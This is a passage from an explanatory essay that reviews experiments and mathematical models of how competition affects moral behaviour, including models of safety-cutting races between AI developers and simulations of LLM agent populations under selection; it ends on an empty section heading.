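In these experiments each person could trade only once per round, so a refusal could prevent harm. In many real markets, someone else would make the sale if one person refused. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested the effect of this difference in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), using trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When each person could trade one unit per round, 16% tried to make trades that brought tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. When each could trade three units in a larger market, 32% did. When any single trader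 could supply the whole market, so that one person's refusal would not prevent a trade, 83% did.

Participants judged the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but the number who acted on that judgement differed. Selection could have produced a similar total of harmful trades without changing anyone's behaviour, because the least scrupulous traders can take the trades that others refuse. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues ran a market in which everyone had roughly average moral preferences, and found just as much harmful trading. Participants also traded more when information from earlier sessions led them to expect more trading by others. The main cause was therefore traders' belief that refusing would make no difference.

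An AI developer that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model can make the same excuse. The excuse is weaker when only a few companies could build the model, because one company's refusal might then delay it by months.

Ziegler and colleagues found some moral erosion even in the market where each person could trade one unit, although they compared it with individual decisions repeated just as many times. Their disagreement with Bartling and colleagues suggests that details of an experiment's design can change its result.

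### Forty-five tests of one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined how much such details matter. They asked 45 research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then assigned 18,123 people to the experiments at random. The designs varied widely:

- In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved. In the competitive version, those who reported more than a randomly chosen opponent earned a bonus, which gave them an extra reason to lie.
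- In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.
- A third gave symbolic medals for performance in a coding task, then let players raise or lower one another's earnings.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. Analysing every design with the same method gave an effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). This means that a random competitor would behave worse than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

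The differences between designs were much larger than the average effect. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, even with unlimited participants, could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.415 to 0.246. Falk and Szech's mouse experiment and the Paris public goods game each used one design, so neither can show what competition does in general.

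Huber and colleagues tried to explain the spread by the type of moral behaviour, whether winning brought money, and whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together these factors explained only about 6% of it. With 45 designs, the study could easily have missed a real difference due to the last factor, which one might have expected to matter a great deal. Individuals competed with one another in all three designs described above, so the small average harm is weak evidence about competition between teams, which had a very different effect in Valencia.

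### From games to companies

Participants in these games usually play for an hour or two and earn a few dozen euros at most. Someone who gives up €10 to save a mouse might not give up €1 billion to protect strangers. Companies can also do things the experiments don't allow, such as lobbying to change the rules or dismissing employees who object. A company can go bankrupt, and an owner who would accept a lower income on principle may not be willing to lose the business.

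Real companies also have reputations that last for years, which could make them behave better than anonymous players. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (2026) cites experiments in which competition for people's trust largely prevented cheating once there was even a little information about past behaviour. This protects people who can take their business elsewhere, which strangers harmed by a sale usually can't do.

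Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how price competition can spread misconduct even among owners who dislike it. He treats ethical conduct as something owners buy more of when they are richer. Suppose a pair of shoes sells for $9 and costs $8 to make with adult workers or $7 with children. An owner who employs only adults makes $1 a pair. If rivals hire children and the price falls to $7.50, that owner loses 50 cents a pair and must hire children too or eventually close.

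Corruption can spread in the same way if it lowers costs. A company that bribes a customs officer to reduce its tariffs can undercut honest importers. But a bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to raises its costs, so price competition doesn't spread it, and the company has a reason to report the official. Shleifer notes an exception where officials have to buy their jobs. The officials who extort the most can then pay the most for those jobs, so both kinds of bribery spread. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *What Is the Effect of Market Competition on Corruption?* describes an argument that competition can reduce extortion, because firms with low profits have little for officials to take.

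Companies can resist this pressure if they earn more than they need to survive. A shoemaker with a famous brand might still charge $9 and keep employing adults, and protests are more likely to persuade it than to persuade a struggling subcontractor. Shleifer also expects competition to improve conduct in the long run by making societies richer, since richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour and to enforce laws against abuses. He argues for this effect but doesn't measure it, and improvement in the long run would do little about harm that can't be undone.

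*Customer-Driven Misconduct* found that service stations cheated more on vehicle emissions tests when they were at greater risk of losing customers to rivals, according to The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012). Drivers want their cars to pass, so a strict station may lose customers to a lenient one. The extra pollution from cars that should have failed harms everyone.

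## Mathematical models of AI developers in a race

A developer that skips a safety test saves time, which may be very valuable if the first company to build a very capable system takes most of the market. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out how much safety the competitors would give up. Their results differ widely, largely because they make different assumptions about how much each unit of safety slows a developer down and who suffers when something goes wrong.

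### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has three steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so a unit of safety costs it a unit of score.
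3. The team with the highest score builds its AI. With probability *s* the AI works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 know each other's strength, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8, and the weaker team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. The weaker team would then have a nearly 30% chance of winning without a disaster, which is better than the zero payoff it gets from losing. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 1.1. The weaker team could match that score only by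 taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

With enmity at 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.8. The weaker team gets 0.4 on average from letting its rival win and could not get more by overtaking it. In general, the stronger team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to all possible capabilities when μ = 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

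| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the leader has a closer rival. The average gap in capability between the best and second-best teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability varies widely. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

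More information about capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts back on safety. But the effect can reverse when capability matters little. For example, with two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

These results depend heavily on how much score a team loses by being safe. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by half a unit, the 42% in the table would fall to 23%. The results also depend on who bears the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster leaves every team with zero, so it hurts them all equally. A team that expected to end up with more than zero after a disaster would take more risk. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race, so any safety that remains comes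 from self-interest rather than ethical restraint.

Another assumption is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at 60 it gives more than 99%. States mostly take more risk as decisiveness rises, because cutting safety then does more to improve their chance of winning. Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in one of the paper's examples). Otherwise it makes the race safer, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

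Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

### Developers who copy the winners

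The teams in these models calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses payoff-biased learning to study which strategies spread.

Pairs of developers race to complete *W* steps. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps. The two also split a small market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they share if they tie. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

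The table shows a developer's average earnings per round, using values from the paper: 100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, unsafe work that is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and a 60% risk of a setback.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely whatever its rival does, although two safe developers earn far more than two unsafe ones. This is a social dilemma like the public goods game, and when developers copy the top earners, the whole population ends up working unsafely.

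When the prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback:

- Below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here, developers do better if all are unsafe, and unsafe work spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers do better if all are safe, but unsafe work still spreads.
- Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, safe work is better for all and also spreads.

If unsafe work is only 10% faster, the middle range is wider than before, running from 9% to 70%, because even the slightest advantage in speed still wins the entire prize. Han and colleagues also find that the middle range grows with more than two competitors, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

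Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A tit-for-tat developer acts safely in the first round, so it is behind an unsafe rival after that round, and the prize is too large for later retaliation to matter. In Henrich's example, by contrast, tit-for-tat spread once partners met more than twice.

In a long race, developers earn mainly from their current products, because the same prize spread over a million steps adds only about 0.01 per round. When there is a 60% risk of a setback and a 10% chance each round that unsafe work is discovered and earns nothing, safe and tit-for-tat developers take over. At lower risks, safe work can spread even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in such cases.

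The paper gives that advice because it measures social welfare as the developers' average earnings. In the short race with a 20% risk, for example, two unsafe developers earn about 62 units each per round and two safe ones earn 51. The unsafe developers' advantage would disappear if a setback also did outsiders about as much damage as a safe developer earns. The paper does consider setbacks that also hurt other competitors. The boundaries for short races stay the same, but in long races, sharing the damage makes each competitor more willing to take risks.

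### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race in which safe developers can respond to what their rivals do. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a safe rival by helping it go faster, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

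Punishment can work even when it greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Suppose a punisher halts both its unsafe rival's progress and its own. The rival then earns nothing and the punisher loses 1 unit per round, but two punishers who meet still earn 51 each. When the prize is large, this makes punishers more likely to replace unsafe developers than to be replaced by them throughout the middle range of risk. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment usually has to reduce the punisher's payoff much less than the offender's to work.

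The result depends on being able to slow or stop a competitor. Refusing to share research with a rival that has its own laboratories may barely slow it. A modest fine also has little effect in a short race. Han and colleagues get the same results when unsafe developers sometimes lose a round's earnings, because the outcome depends on the prize.

Very efficient punishment leads to over-regulation when the risk is low. A punisher that can slow an unsafe rival below its own speed, at little loss to itself, will win the race, so safe work spreads even where all the developers would gain from moving faster. Han and colleagues warn about this outcome, but it is a loss only if the setbacks don't hurt outsiders.

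Rewards avoid this problem, but they have to give the recipient more speed than they take from the giver. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe partner's, rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers when the risk is above 44%, down from 78% without rewards. If it gives up as much as it adds, the threshold stays at 78%. Rewarders also remain rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting help and giving none. Free-riding on punishment caused the same difficulty in the models of cultural group selection.

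Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that sanctions work better once people know the risk is high. The advice on rewards is less convincing, because too little safety may be a much worse mistake than too little speed if the unknown risk falls mainly on the public.

### What could make cooperation pay

Racing isn't always this destructive, since competing drug companies mostly don't sell untested medicines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, suggest that this is because regulation, liability and customers' choices make unsafe products expensive for their makers, which raises the "bottom" of any race to an acceptable level.

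They treat responsible development as a choice between cooperating and defecting, and identify five things that favour cooperation:

- trust that the rival will cooperate
- a large gain when both cooperate
- a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone
- a small gain for one that exploits a cooperative rival
- a large loss when both defect

In the short race, if the risk of a setback is 60%, a developer earns more by working unsafely against a safe rival than by being safe too, so no amount of trust makes safety the better choice. At a 70% risk, working unsafely against a safe rival earns 45.7 units a round, while mutual safety still earns 51. A developer should then be safe if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will be too. If liability adds a further loss of 10 units a round for unsafe work, that threshold falls to 45%. A penalty can therefore support cooperation even if it is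 too small to make safety the better choice whatever the rival does, because each developer also expects the penalty to restrain the other.

Askell and colleagues doubt that existing incentives are strong enough to keep AI development safe. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company can't pay damages greater than its assets, so liability does least to prevent the worst disasters. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body works better than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator can back it with penalties.

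Their pessimism about competition depends on the assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be false, since later entrants in many markets learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If customers will wait for a better product, a developer can spend three months on testing and lose little.

### Safety research that makes a race more dangerous

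In the short race, reducing the risk of unsafe work can make setbacks far more common. When the risk is 80%, safe work spreads and setbacks become rare. If researchers find a way to reduce the risk to 70%, below the 78% boundary, unsafe work takes over and each developer faces a 70% chance of a setback.

This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies it in a race between two states. Each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

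In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster, both states deploy it. If the chance is above about 20%, both can hold back while one leads, and use only the weaker version if the other catches up. An improvement that takes the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall danger. Much larger improvements reduce it again, because the technology is then fairly safe even when used recklessly.

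Safety research can backfire only when states are close to changing their minds about whether to deploy the powerful version. If both would deploy it anyway, any safety improvement helps. Bitter rivals are more often in that position, so safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A capable state that is slightly behind a hated rival may gamble on an untested technology, then become more careful once it catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a close rival always makes the leader less safe when capabilities are public. That model assumes that the highest score always wins and that nobody can wait for safer technology, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a state that is behind can win by luck, and waiting makes each version safer.

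### Pacing and verification

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of even a very large catastrophe may not stop companies from racing if the winner gains a large advantage and the disaster hits every competitor. Suppose, for example, that deploying first is worth 10 units, and whoever deploys creates a 10% chance of a disaster in which each company loses *D*. If a company expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.1*D* from deploying and −0.1*D* from holding back. Deploying is better by 10 units, however large *D* is. Traders in the vaccine experiment reasoned similarly when they believed that refusing a sale would prevent nothing.

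Stopping can be in a competitor's interest if its rival would stop too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have worked out conditions under which two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention.

In the first model of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), each of two companies develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Development can cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but using existing technology is harmless. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 1% if its rival had stopped, but carry a 2% chance of disaster. A company whose rival has stopped will then stop too. If each company immediately sees what the other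 does, either can stop first, knowing the other will follow, so neither develops past this point.

The argument weakens when companies learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long, a company that stops lets its rival keep growing for a long time and is still exposed to the danger. Neither company may then have an incentive to stop while the other races, and if both race forever, disaster is certain. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each prefers that the other stop first. Under some conditions on profits, the average distance by which they overshoot has an upper limit proportional to the average delay, so inspectors who halved the delay would roughly halve that limit.

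Trust matters as well as inspection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can initially make things worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Still faster monitoring restores the incentive to stop first, because the rival will respond quickly.

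Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), lets companies pause and restart, so it is closer to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the model, safety advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than development's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety, both companies risk disaster, even during a pause.

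A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Two companies that start level with safety earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

where λ is the rate of disaster while they race, taken here as constant. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety advances at half of top speed. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or slightly less than a 10% chance of disaster each year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the threshold falls to 0.04, because pacing requires less of a slowdown.

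Two companies may race even when both would earn more by pacing, because each would like to get ahead while the other holds back. In the model, racing is self-enforcing at low risk, but permanent pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are self-enforcing, so companies that would prefer to pace together can keep racing because neither expects the other to slow down. At high risk, only pacing is self-enforcing. Faster safety progress shrinks the range of risk in which racing is self-enforcing but never eliminates it.

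Verification matters because a company can keep its best models to itself. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it, during which rivals can't see it. A longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Inspections that covered only released products would therefore miss the most tempting way to break an agreement, which is to build new capabilities and delay releasing them.

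Rivals might also give one another incentives to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the lagging competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, provided that the lagging competitor values the shared knowledge more than the chance to develop the technology it gives up.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies also took losses to society into account, but companies may more often ignore those losses. If an accident would injure thousands of strangers but leave both companies in business, λ is close to zero in the companies' calculations, and racing is in their self-interest.

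## Experiments that put AI agents under selection

To put AI agents under selection, researchers remove those that do badly, copy the instructions of those that do well, and see which behavior spreads. The models stay the same, unlike in experiments that train them to compete. Researchers can repeat the process many times because a whole population of agents costs little to run, whereas nobody can rerun the AI industry to see how often its careful developers survive.

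### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave twelve agents 10 units each and paired them at random for twelve rounds. In each pair, the donor chose how much to give away, and the recipient received double that amount. The agents alternated between the two roles. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could not repay its donor.

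Generosity makes the whole population far richer. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives half of what it has, the average final balance is about 394 units, and if every donor gives everything, it is 30,720. But each gift makes the giver poorer, so a lone free-rider does best unless others respond by giving it less.

The agents could do so because each donor saw what share the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and what that partner's own partner had given one round earlier. The donor could therefore tell whether a recipient who had refused to help had refused a stingy partner or a generous one.

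After each game, the six richest agents stayed and six newcomers replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this process for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. All agents in a population used the same model.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude agent began by giving 40%, and one tenth-generation Claude agent began by giving 62%. Two GPT-4o agents from the same generations began with 20% and 6%. The same selection rules therefore made the Claude population more generous and the GPT-4o population less generous.

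Even Claude's populations became cooperative in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold. But chance alone would put the three highest starting averages in the three cooperative runs one time in ten, so the threshold is only a plausible guess. If it exists, similar populations could settle into very different norms, and competition between groups could then select among those norms, though the experiment didn't include such competition.

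All the gains in this game go to the agents themselves. Vallinder and Hughes point out that people wouldn't want agents from different firms to cooperate in fixing prices, and the game doesn't show whether generous agents would refuse to do so.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and in two generations of GPT-4o's. But Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, a population could become more generous even if survival were random.

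### What happens without selection

Pilgrim and colleagues separated these two causes with the version of their arithmetic market that had no payments and replaced agents at random. This neutral condition keeps variation and inheritance, but agents that do well are no more likely to be copied, so any change must come from chance or from the rewording itself.

Comparison with the neutral condition lowers the estimate of how much selection improved accuracy in the market that fined mistakes, but raises the estimate of how much it reduced accuracy in the market that charged for each token. Accuracy in the token-charging market fell by 27 percentage points to 10%, while in the neutral condition it rose to 67%. If rewording had the same effect in that market as in the neutral condition, selection reduced accuracy by about 57 points.

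The comparison also weakens the evidence that fining mistakes made agents use more tokens per answer. Agents in the market with fines went from 312 tokens to 443 by the end, but agents in the neutral condition reached 383, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### How a market can remove a trait it does not price

Each agent in these markets started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the first market, a wrong answer drew a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The early agents were right 37% of the time. At that rate an agent loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt after about five rounds.

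In the second market, each output token cost 1 unit and mistakes carried no penalty. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the early agents used 309, which would also have bankrupted them after about five rounds. Average use fell to 160 by the end.

Accuracy fell along with length because the two traits are correlated, so selection on one also changes the other. The correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than the market. The agents had to multiply five-digit numbers without a separate reasoning stage, and those that wrote out their working made fewer mistakes.

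The first term of the Price equation shows why accuracy fell. An agent's earnings per round were 100 minus the tokens it used, so

Cov(earnings, accuracy) = −Cov(tokens, accuracy)

Longer answers were more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and the one on the left is negative. Agents that earned more were less accurate on average, and their prompts spread.

In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founding prompt, which never happened in the neutral condition. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In the market that fined mistakes, late prompts included instructions to double-check calculations.

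No agent in either market knew the payment rule or that it could go bankrupt, and none received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. The decline in accuracy therefore involved no scheming, so checking the agents for bad intentions would not have revealed that the population was becoming useless to its customers.

Real customers usually pay for computing and also care about mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test that combination, but their results allow a rough estimate of how large the penalty for mistakes would have to be. By the end, agents in the first market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the second and were right 84 percentage points more often. If both kinds had to pay for tokens, the accurate ones would earn more only if each mistake cost at least 283/0.84, or about 340 units. With a fine of 500, customers would have to catch about two-thirds of the mistakes.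 Checking whether an agent misled a stranger is much harder than checking a sum.

### Users who copy better-paid assistants

In the donor game and the arithmetic market, each population ran on one model. Willis and colleagues instead had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini compete with each other. They told each model to be either "collective" or "selfish", or used a synonym such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The model then wrote strategies and turned each one into a short computer program.

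The programs played three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds:

- a public goods game with *k* = 2
- a collective risk game, in which everyone gets 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit
- a common pool game, in which players harvest a shared stock and can take either a moderate amount or twice as much

In the common pool game, the stock recovers fully if everyone takes the moderate amount, but it disappears permanently if everyone takes double that amount when the stock is full.

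The researchers simulated 512 users who each had an assistant. After several games, each user compared results with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. A few users switched at random. The table shows the shares after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, with the collective share before the slash and the selfish share after it. Welfare ranges from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

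| Game and group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 13% / 24% | 17% / 27% | 9% / 9% | 65% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 6% / 31% | 4% / 13% | 9% / 38% | 57% |
| Common pool, 4 | 7% / 1% | 43% / 41% | 6% / 2% | 91% |
| Public goods, 64 | 1% / 8% | 2% / 16% | 8% / 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 1% / 5% | 1% / 6% | 7% / 80% | 23% |
| Common pool, 64 | 9% / 38% | 5% / 14% | 6% / 29% | 15% |

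Groups of 64 did badly in all three games, and at least 80% of users ended up with selfish assistants.

One reason is that contributing becomes more of a sacrifice in a larger group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, a single contribution seldom decides whether a large group reaches its target.

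Large groups are also too similar to each other for competition between them to matter. Suppose half of all users have collective assistants and the groups form at random. The chance that at least three-quarters of a group's members are collective is 31% for a group of four, but less than 1 in 10,000 for a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that the mostly collective small groups earn enough for the collective attitude to persist, even though selfish members do better in mixed groups.

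This can only be part of the explanation. In random groups of *n* players, an average of 1/*n* of the variance is between groups, or 25% for groups of four and 1.6% for groups of 64. The variance rule requires 50% in this public goods game, so players who always contributed would decline even in groups of four. The collective programs probably did better because most of them contributed only while enough others did. They could cooperate for 20 rounds in a good group and stop early in a bad one. In a group of 64, a program that stops contributing because of a few free-riders also hurts dozens of cooperators, which is Henrich's objection to reciprocity in large groups.

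Selection in the main experiment was also fairly weak. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the collective share in the four-player public goods game fell from 40% to 18%. Some of the cooperation in small groups may therefore have lasted only because users were slow to copy the highest earners.

The attitude labels don't always predict how the programs behave. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection left Gemini's selfish programs with 87% of the users, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. With only three other players, over-harvesting quickly hurts the harvester too, so a selfish program that leaves some of the stock for later is showing prudence rather than ethical restraint. In groups of 64, even populations consisting only of Gemini's collective programs reached only about half of the possible welfare.

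### Punishment and rules made by vote

Free-riders are easier to deter if other agents can penalise them individually. In a second version of the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors give up some of their own units to take twice as many from the recipient. With this option, populations of Claude agents became richer on average, and more of their runs ended in cooperation.

Yet Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have caused the improvement, or it may have been luck, since there were again only five runs. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer, because every unit spent on punishment destroyed three units in total. GPT-4o agents seldom punished and changed little.

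Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried out the strategies from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model of punishment on eight agents. The agents ate together and split the bill equally, so anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed most of the extra price on to the others. Each agent followed one of four strategies:

- order the cheap meal and punish those who don't
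- order the cheap meal and also punish those who fail to punish (the "moralists")
- order the cheap meal and punish nobody
- order the expensive meal until punished, then switch to the cheap one

After each meal, agents could adopt the strategy of a better-off agent. When the researchers let the language model set the penalty for punished agents, those that ordered the expensive meal until punished took over, by the second meal in one of the two populations. When the researchers fixed the penalty at three or six times the punisher's own loss, the two punishing strategies replaced the others.

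The researchers ran only six simulations, and with eight agents, luck can easily decide which strategy wins. The agents also followed their assigned strategies without error, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model would act fairly on its own. But it suggests that the size of the penalty can matter more than whether anyone is willing to punish. A group of agents that can set its own penalties might set them too low to work.

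Gupta, Zhong and colleagues gave agents less information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025). The agents harvested a shared, renewable resource without knowing the formula that linked their actions to their wealth. After each round, an agent's wealth rose by the amount it harvested and fell by the amount it ate, spent on punishing others, and lost through being punished. The agents saw how some of their peers had done and voted on a rule for the next round.

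Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple programs in place of language models. Cooperation among the programs faded after the researchers turned off punishment. They then compared language models in rich and poor environments, with altruistic or selfish starting strategies. Punishment and learning from peers could produce cooperation in different models, but some sustained it better than others.

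This is weaker evidence about selection than the other experiments. The language-model agents read about their peers' results and decided what to change, rather than copying one another's strategies directly. Gupta and colleagues also count a society as collapsed once a single agent starves, so they stop measuring survival before the loss of unsuccessful agents could change the population.

### Moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

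The experiment most favourable to the claim that moral agents survive gave agents moral characters from the start. Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, placed eight agents in a simulated world of plants and prey, with two agents of each type:

- universal agents, who help everyone and never rob or fight, even after others exploit them
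- reciprocal agents, who help those who would help them back
- kin-focused agents, who help only their relatives
- selfish agents, who help nobody, including their own children

Agents lost health over time and regained it by eating. They could gather plants safely or hunt prey for more food, but hunting alone was risky. They could also talk, share, rob, fight and have children, who always inherited their parent's type. Agents died by the age of 20 time steps and a run lasted 80, so a type needed several generations to last until the end.

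The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at that point. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, two rounds of talk per step, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk per step | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
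| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Overall, universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4.

The setting had the clearest effect on the kin-focused agents. When food was plentiful, they accepted help from universal agents and spent their own surplus on their families, which soon grew large enough to support themselves. When food was scarce, other agents could see their type and avoided hunting with them. When there was less time to talk, the kin-focused agents rarely got the firm promises they wanted before joining a hunt, and missed out on the meat.

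Universal agents did best when types were hidden. They never attacked anyone, so others had little reason to mistake them for enemies. Reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged potential allies as selfish. Selfish agents' behaviour soon revealed their type, and in the scarce setting they also attacked one another as rivals for food.

Four runs per setting are too few to show which of the two leading types does better. The project's website, *Investigating Moral Evolution via LLM-based Agent Simulation* (2026), reports that universal agents win when communication is limited, but in the paper's counts, reciprocal agents lead by three runs to two.

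### How much the assigned roles decide

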